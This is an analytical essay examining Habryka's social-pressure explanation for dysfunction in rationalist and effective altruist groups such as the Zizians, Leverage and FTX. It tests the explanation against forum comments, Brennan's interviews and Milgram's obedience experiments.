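Another commenter recalled hearing Bankman-Fried say roughly the opposite at a talk. The person who wrote the reply then checked and found that the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making foundation, had endorsed a figure of 15% for the risk from AI if advanced AI arrives by 2070. That person still remembered Bankman-Fried as fairly unworried, but concluded that they "must be misremembering at least something".

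The correction weakens the reply but gives the flypaper theory little support. A man who sees a 15% chance of catastrophe has a reason to want money quickly, but nobody in the thread showed that this was why Bankman-Fried took his customers' deposits. LaSota's group is harder to judge. lc thought the threat from AI was the foundation of LaSota's worldview, which contradicts the reply, but lc's point was that the group's alleged crimes didn't address that threat.

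Fear of AI can change how people live. The EA Forum post *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* excerpts a Bloomberg interview with a man who said he came to believe that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years. He dropped out of school, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from old friends who weren't working on the problem. He thought people in this state were easy to manipulate. His story supports Habryka's explanation at least as well as it supports the flypaper theory, because he lost the friends and prospects that would have made it easier to leave a bad group.

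### Did the communities supply the ingredients for cults?

The most popular comment on the EA Forum version was by titotal, who argued that effective altruism and rationalism are not cults but contain so many of the ingredients that it is fairly easy to start one. Among the ingredients were:

- a higher purpose, such as saving the world
- costly signs of membership, such as giving away a large part of one's income
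- jargon, odd rituals and a willingness to break social norms
- group houses and jobs that keep members among themselves
- revered texts, and a belief that the rest of the world is crazy
- an imminent apocalypse, brought about by AI

titotal thought many of these were good or correct in themselves. What the wider communities lack is enforced conformity and control by a leader. titotal had criticized Yudkowsky on LessWrong and received plenty of upvotes for it. But if an unethical or unwell leader takes over a small company or group house, members may lose their home or income by leaving, and the leader can excuse abuse as one more broken norm in the service of the greater good.

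Habryka wanted to replace the cult model with "conformity + insecurity + novelty". He particularly disliked the cult model's emphasis on rituals and jargon, since academia and nearly every religion have both. Ozzie Gooen found cults a useful comparison as long as people treat them as a matter of degree. Gooen thought FTX's inner circle looked somewhat cult-like, but thought the same of a number of startups.

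Habryka is right about jargon, but otherwise his explanation and titotal's are more alike than their exchange suggests. The abusive group titotal describes also depends on conformity, and it traps people in much the same way. The two disagree mainly about whether a leader has to impose the conformity or members can produce it among themselves.

titotal answered that Habryka's model couldn't explain where the trouble occurs. There seemed to be far more incidents among rationalists than among effective altruists, and far more in the San Francisco Bay Area than elsewhere. A university group in Belgium has fewer of the ingredients, and its members have lives and friends outside it. David Moss defended the model with his suggestion that, outside rationalist circles, social pressure mostly makes effective altruists boring. Habryka could also have claimed the Belgian example for himself, because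 he recommends having friends outside the group.

In another reply to titotal in the comments on Habryka's EA Forum post, a commenter denied that there was any such pattern. The commenter said that FTX had little to do with rationalists, was not in the Bay Area and had relatively few connections there. The commenter also cared at least ten times more about preventing another FTX than about preventing all the other cases, and added that early Leverage was in the Bay Area but belonged more to effective altruism than to rationalism.

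Another commenter disputed the part about Leverage, saying that in 2013 more than half its staff were rationalists who quoted Yudkowsky's essays, and only one was arguably more of an effective altruist. The commenter added that Leverage shared donors with Yudkowsky's institute but not with CEA. How Leverage is classified matters a lot because there are only three cases. FTX counts as effective altruist and the LaSota crew as rationalist, so whichever community gets Leverage looks twice as dangerous as the other. titotal may have had many smaller incidents in mind, but nobody in the exchange counted them.

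A LessWrong reader thought the communities' weakness might be their lack of central control. If a Catholic preaches something alarming, the Church can say that it isn't Catholic teaching, but nobody has the authority to disown a sinister project started in the name of rationality. Another reader answered that most religions, including Islam and the Protestant churches, have no such authority either, and that giving rationalists strong leadership would make a cult more likely. The first reader then suggested publishing a list of bad ideas that people wrongly associate with the movement, but admitted the list might advertise them.

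Someone also tried to explain why recruits trust such leaders in the first place. Suppose you care about farm animals and notice that most people avoid the subject or make excuses. If one person speaks honestly about it, you will reasonably trust that person more and everyone else less, including on other subjects. Someone replied that the mistake is to treat everyone else as a single group. Most people outside the Zizians aren't vegan, but most vegans are among them. Knowing this is less helpful if you want friends who are vegan, rationalist and perhaps also trans, because very few may live nearby.

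### What about the leaders?

Chana Messinger made Ryan Carey's question about leaders more concrete by asking whether the leader has to be insecure, since Bankman-Fried didn't seem very insecure. Messinger also asked what anyone could have predicted that would favor Habryka's model over a simpler one, such as that many members are young and will grow out of it. Nobody in the thread answered.

Karl von Wendt would look first for narcissism. He argued that pathological narcissists crave admiration and are good at manipulating people, so altruistic movements attract them and they often end up in charge. He cited estimates that 1% to 6% of adults are narcissists, which he took to mean about one in every group of 100. Judging from a distance, he thought Bankman-Fried might be one. He admitted he couldn't back up his claims about leaders with facts.

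A community of 10,000 would have at least 100 narcissists by von Wendt's figures, so their presence can't explain why only a handful of its groups ended in disaster. He thought really dangerous narcissists were much rarer, which makes his explanation more plausible. But he also thought the "covert" type was almost impossible to detect, so people could easily claim after any disaster that one had been involved, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

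David Mathers suggested greed as an explanation for FTX, and NickLaing thought it the most likely one. It is simpler because it needs no theory of groups, but it doesn't help explain Leverage, and hardly anyone in the threads used it to explain the Zizians.

Another LessWrong commenter objected to any explanation that left out personal choice. In the commenter's account, people who do something wrong can admit it and make amends. If they don't, they have to keep justifying what they did, and may hurt more people in the process. The commenter thought LaSota kept choosing to justify the wrongs rather than admit them. This could explain why someone who has gone too far continues even when there is nobody left to impress.

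Brennan's account of Leverage offers some support for Habryka's view that leaders are under the same pressure as everyone else. It describes a trainer who broke people down in six-hour sessions while having panic attacks from her own sessions. But Habryka also writes that people with "really quite atypical brains" sometimes gain power and set bad incentives for everyone below them. In those cases, he and von Wendt would largely agree about the leader, and Habryka's theory would explain only why the others went along.

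Habryka's prediction that lone extremists should be very rare is more useful, because it distinguishes his explanation from some of its rivals. Loners have no group to impress or lose their place in. If iceman is right, someone who reads a dangerous argument alone and believes it should be at nearly as much risk of becoming extreme as someone who hears it in a group house, and perhaps at more, because no housemates are there to ridicule it.

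Violence is a better test of this than fraud, since one person can carry out an attack, but running a fraudulent exchange the size of FTX takes staff. Even with violence, someone has to decide whether an attacker who lived alone but spent every evening on a forum was acting alone.

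## Does the evidence support the model?

Habryka gives four reasons to believe his explanation. Yudkowsky anticipated much of it, and it fits the Zizians, FTX, and what Habryka learned from studying cults.

Yudkowsky's writing is the best evidence of the four. He described a similar process more than ten years before Habryka, using examples of cults from outside the rationalist community, before that community had produced many disasters of its own. He therefore could not have fitted the theory to FTX. But he mostly described how moderates leave and how causes in general drift toward cultishness. Habryka emphasized insecurity and the signaling race after FTX had collapsed, so those parts of the model deserve less credit for foresight. Yudkowsky's warning that every cause tends to become a cult would also have seemed correct whichever group went wrong.

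Habryka's research on cults is harder to assess because he doesn't name any. He says his theory predicts that the most insecure members will do the most extreme things, and that "a bunch of cult situations" confirm this. That would be good evidence if someone had judged how insecure the members were before they did anything extreme, since it is easy to find insecurity in almost anyone's past afterwards.

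Habryka thinks the Zizians were insecure people who badly wanted to belong, found a group that offered them a place, and went crazy trying to meet its standards. This is plausible, but he doesn't describe any occasion on which a member did something extreme to keep their place. Such an example would be difficult to find, since the group has no former members to interview and current ones tend to cut off their old friends, according to Brennan, who wrote two years later.

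### Were there purges at FTX?

Habryka's best guess is that people joined FTX and Alameda for the resources, and that the group then repeatedly kicked out anyone who wasn't "extremely hardcore" by its standard, which kept everyone else insecure.

One LessWrong commenter on Habryka's post found this too vague to check and asked for examples. The commenter believed many bad things about the two companies, including that they lied to investors from the start and that most employees couldn't have estimated the company's value to within a factor of four. Many of the people the commenter considered sensible about risk had also left Alameda early or in a mass resignation. But people quit for many reasons that have little to do with fitting in, such as an incompetent boss or a disagreement about strategy.

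Someone else thought Bankman-Fried "rarely ever fired anyone", but had heard that he sidelined people who wouldn't take reckless risks. Those people often quit because their jobs had become unpleasant or they had ethical qualms, which would still be evaporative cooling. Someone replied that there may not have been much formal firing, but that many people felt they had been fired or pushed out. According to the same reply, there was an inner circle of 5 to 15 people. It was usually clear who belonged, though two or three people were always drifting in or out, and anyone outside lost most of their power over the organization.

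The account of an inner circle is the closest anyone in the thread came to showing the insecurity that Habryka's explanation depends on. But it is hearsay, and it suggests that people were competing for power at a very rich company as much as for acceptance. Habryka allows for this, since he thinks competition for something scarce can also start a signaling race. But the more his explanation relies on competition for power, the closer it comes to the simple greed that David Mathers suggested.

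Bankman-Fried is a bigger problem for the model. In 2023, Chana Messinger doubted that he was very insecure. In April 2024, another reader, DPiepgrass, went further in the comments on *Understanding FTX's crimes*, an anonymous EA Forum post setting out the case against Bankman-Fried. DPiepgrass argued that Bankman-Fried didn't seem to be trying to fit in at all, because he kept doing things that none of his peers wanted.

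DPiepgrass quoted two stories from Alameda's early days. One, from Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite*, is about Modelbot, an automated trading system that colleagues feared could lose all the firm's money, some $170 million, within an hour. They agreed that Bankman-Fried could run it only while he and at least one other person watched. As soon as the colleague who had negotiated this went home to bed, Bankman-Fried switched it on and fell asleep. In the other story, told by the columnist Matt Levine, Alameda lost track of $4 million of investors' money. The rest of the management team wanted to tell the investors. Bankman-Fried thought the money would probably turn up and preferred to say it was still there, so the others quit.

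Habryka replied that Bankman-Fried had "some initial tendencies for reckless behavior", which evaporative cooling at FTX then "greatly exacerbated". He said that driving away everyone who couldn't stand Bankman-Fried's methods was exactly the process he had meant. DPiepgrass accepted that this might describe the company, but argued that it didn't describe Bankman-Fried, who had consistently been the most extreme person there and had pushed the others out himself.

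DPiepgrass seems to be right. In 2023 Habryka guessed that leaders are mostly products of the same pressures as their followers. In his 2024 comment, Bankman-Fried was already reckless and the group only made him worse. This gives Bankman-Fried's character a much larger role, though Habryka didn't present it as a change of mind.

The model better explains why nobody stopped Bankman-Fried. People who objected to his methods had left Alameda years before the collapse. According to *Understanding FTX's crimes*, only four people were allowed to know the true state of the finances, and none had a background in accounting. Investors tried to get Bankman-Fried to hire a chief financial officer, but he mocked them and refused.

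### What did people from the groups say?

The best evidence on Leverage and the Zizians is Brennan's August 2025 article in *Asterisk* magazine. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with various groups, including Leverage, the Zizians and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Brennan had access that few journalists could get, since the ten included exes, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child.

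Much of what they said supports Habryka. Most members of the troubled groups were in precarious positions, for example because they were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to afford a place to sleep in the Bay Area. They were also particularly likely to be transgender, and many trans people have lost the support of their families. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups, had seen some people come out of an organization with very good experiences and others come out of the same one with very bad experiences. She thought a major difference was whether people felt secure enough to push back or leave.

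But insecure people can also do well in a demanding group. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and out of work when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He believed the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He did learn, his mood improved, and he now works as a programmer and gives to charity. Habryka could reply that Benton House happened to reward useful things, but then insecurity and a demanding standard don't tell us much about how a group will turn out.

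The evidence on isolation supports the model more clearly. One of Brennan's interviewees, when asked how people could tell that their project wasn't a cult, answered, "You leave the house regularly." Researchers at Leverage lived together, which saved money, and Leverage handled their meals, transport and mail. Many also found their friends, partners and therapy there, and some felt helpless after they left. Other rationalists unintentionally made the isolation worse, because Leverage staff had to justify their employer at every party and so went to fewer of them.

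A LessWrong commenter had already pointed out to Habryka that people in all three of his groups lived and worked together. The response was that people at universities and in religious communities often do too. That is true, but a student who falls out with a professor doesn't usually lose their home, therapist and partner at once.

Secrecy had roughly the effects Habryka would expect. Research groups at Leverage hid their work even from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't act as a check on the rest, and the troubled ones became paranoid about sabotage, sometimes by demons. At Black Lotus, the leader, Brent Dill, made his actions seem to have more support than they had. If a follower objected to something he had done, he would ask several others about it. Even if three of them thought he was wrong, he could send a fourth who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

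The interviewees disagreed with the cult model about as often as they supported it. People from Leverage said that there was no single wrongdoer, and that in the worst research groups everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator. This is the pattern Habryka describes when he says members can pressure one another without a sinister leader. Brennan, on the other hand, thinks Black Lotus would have been fine without Dill.

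Evaporative cooling matches the evidence poorly. Going by Brennan's article, Leverage went wrong partly because too few people left. Leverage didn't like firing people, so it moved them to another research group when they were a poor fit. It kept people whom its psychological theories were harming, and people who were harming others. Perhaps individual research groups became more extreme as their moderates transferred out, but Brennan doesn't report this.

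### Beliefs, AI and ten-hour conversations

The most serious difficulty for Habryka's model is that most of Brennan's interviewees "took great pains" to say that beliefs were the core of the problem, though they agreed that isolation and other social pressures made things worse. Long before anyone was hurt, the Zizians had argued seriously for a version of decision theory on which you should always escalate when threatened, and Brennan thinks they acted on it.

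At Leverage, the trouble started with Connection Theory, which was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Staff practiced "belief reporting", in which they resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly annoyed with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. Later, researchers began to think that mental processes could pass between people through things like tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Eventually, even deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries meant working around other people's beliefs about magic, and rival factions fought with occult rituals.

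Habryka has an answer to this. If people profess extreme beliefs to show devotion, and come to hold them sincerely, they will later say the beliefs drove them. But if he discounts what members say about their own motives, he can't rely on what they say about insecurity in the same interviews.

Maximilian Snyder's case is harder to explain with the model. He is accused of killing Curtis Lind, the landlord, who was the main witness against several Zizians. Before his arrest, he seems to have had little contact with LaSota apart from reading her blog. If he killed Lind and had equally little contact with the rest of the group, hardly anyone could have pressured him. But he might have known other members, or wanted to belong to a group he had only read about.

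AI also came up much more in the interviews than in Habryka's post. Many rationalists want to stop AI from wiping out humanity but don't have the skills to help. Some drift from one small grant to the next, and the unlucky ones end up in a dysfunctional group. People who think their depression or ADHD is stopping them from preventing human extinction will try almost anything to cure it. One interviewee said of the Zizians that such high stakes make small things seem about as big as large ones, so that a gunfight with the police feels like an argument about who washed the dishes.

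Preventing extinction can serve as the demanding standard in Habryka's model. It is an unusually harsh standard, because most people who try to meet it will feel that they have failed.

*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* describes something similar at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's own organization. Its author was a researcher there from 2015 to 2017. After leaders came to expect human-level AI fairly soon, MIRI became very secretive and told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People also tried hard to convince the author that talking openly about AI, even in the abstract, endangered the world. In October 2017 the author had a psychotic break, which involved psychedelics, and came to believe that subtle mental movements could destroy everything. At least three other people close to MIRI or the Center for Applied Rationality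 (CFAR), which teaches reasoning workshops, also spent time in psychiatric institutions.

The author was answering a claim that established rationalist communities have good norms, and that things get weird in isolated splinter groups with a strong leader and new rules. If the author is right, the account fits poorly with the "novelty" in Habryka's recipe, since MIRI was one of the oldest institutions in the community. But most of the harm in the account was done to people inside, and the author says it is hard to hold MIRI or CFAR responsible for all of it.

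Brennan thinks the best warning sign is how members spend their days. Someone close to a dysfunctional group remembered "really tense ten-hour conversations" about whether eating the last chip meant you intended to let your comrades down. People from healthier groups remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job, or scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Within Leverage, the team that incubated a cryptocurrency was healthier than the teams that analyzed one another for hours. CFAR, which mostly tests its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, also avoided the worst dysfunction.

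Brennan's explanation is that a practical goal keeps beliefs in contact with reality, because you either achieve it or you don't. Such a goal also leaves members less room to guess at what others will count as devotion, so the explanation fits Habryka's account of social miasma. But FTX had customers, competitors and a balance sheet, and its leaders presumably didn't have time for ten-hour conversations about chips, so Brennan's explanation would have wrongly predicted that FTX was safe.

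Brennan interviewed only ten people to cover several groups, and found them through a close-knit community. Brennan compares bad rationalist groups with good ones, but not with similar groups elsewhere. One interviewee suspected that rationalists aren't any more dysfunctional than other people, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and even murder are not unusual, but people talk about them more when the culprits have an elaborate philosophy. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless. Without a comparable count for, say, startups or yoga schools, we can't tell whether rationalists have an unusual number of such groups for Habryka to explain.

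### Would nine people in ten give in?

Habryka's claim that about 90% of people could be pressed into extreme behavior rests partly on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s. Milgram's volunteers thought they were giving another person electric shocks for wrong answers, but the shocks were fake. An experimenter told the volunteers to keep increasing the voltage.

*Meta-Milgram*, a re-analysis of the experiments, notes that Milgram ran 23 versions, usually with only 40 people each and sometimes with 20. In the version at Yale, 62.5% went to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 47.5% in an industrial setting in Bridgeport. With 40 people in each group, that is 25 people against 19, a difference that could easily be chance, though people usually attribute it to Yale's prestige.

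Newer experiments have found higher rates of obedience, but they required less of volunteers. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, volunteers had ten shock switches, the highest at 150 volts. Some taught the student before the test, while others only gave the test. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, half the volunteers expected to change places with the person they were shocking, which made almost no difference.

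| Volunteers | What they were asked to do | How many did it all |
|---|---|---|
| Milgram, Yale | Go up to 450 volts | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Milgram, Bridgeport | Go up to 450 volts | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Only examined the student | Go up to 150 volts | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Taught the student first | Go up to 150 volts | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |
| Did not expect to change places | Press ten buttons | 17 of 20 (85%) |
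| Expected to change places | Press ten buttons | 18 of 20 (90%) |

So Habryka's figure matches the share of people who will obey at a third of Milgram's maximum voltage. More than a third of the volunteers at Yale refused to go to the full voltage.

*Manufacturing Pessimism* cites archival research suggesting that Milgram kept adjusting his procedure to get high rates of compliance, and argues that he reported the results selectively. It doesn't deny that situations influence people. The criticism undermines the use of Milgram's numbers as a measure of how people normally behave. It does less damage to Habryka's claim about what people could be made to do in the wrong surroundings, because an experimenter who adjusts the surroundings until most people comply is testing more or less that.

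The larger problem is that Milgram tested obedience to a stranger in charge, in a single session. Habryka is interested in the approval of friends over months or years, which might well be more powerful. But months also give people time to have doubts, think them over and talk to their families. The experiments make it believable that most people would do something bad under pressure, but they don't show that 90% would join in a murder or a long fraud.

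### Lone extremists and lasting communes

Habryka's prediction that lone extremists are very rare has some famous counterexamples. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, sent bombs for 17 years, mostly from a cabin in Montana, and killed three people. Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 without accomplices. Two cases don't show how common such people are. To find out, someone would have to compare the number of attackers who acted alone with the number who belonged to groups. Even that comparison could mislead, because groups are easier to infiltrate. If the police stop more of their plots, loners will make up a larger share of successful attackers than of people who try.

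Both men also wanted an audience. Kaczynski got newspapers to publish his 35,000-word essay, and Breivik emailed a manifesto to about a thousand people shortly before his attack. If Habryka said they were trying to impress a mostly imagined group, almost every extremist would count as belonging to a group, and the prediction couldn't be proved wrong.

His claim that dangerous groups don't last long also needs some qualification. The Peoples Temple lasted more than 20 years before over 900 people died at Jonestown in 1978. That is short for a religion but long enough to do great harm. Some very demanding groups have lasted for centuries, though they don't contradict Habryka, who was talking about groups that drive people to extreme action. The Hutterites have shared their property since the 1500s, and Benedictine monks have been giving up marriage and personal possessions for about 1,500 years.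 We remember these groups because they survived, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical commune lasts.

But they do show that a demanding standard doesn't have to keep rising. One reason may be that the Benedictines wrote theirs down. Their rule sets out when to pray, work and sleep, so a nervous monk can find out what the others expect and stop there. Effective altruists have a similar standard for donations, a pledge to give away 10% of their income, so a nervous donor can know how much is enough. But nobody has written down a similar standard for how much a person should do to prevent human extinction.
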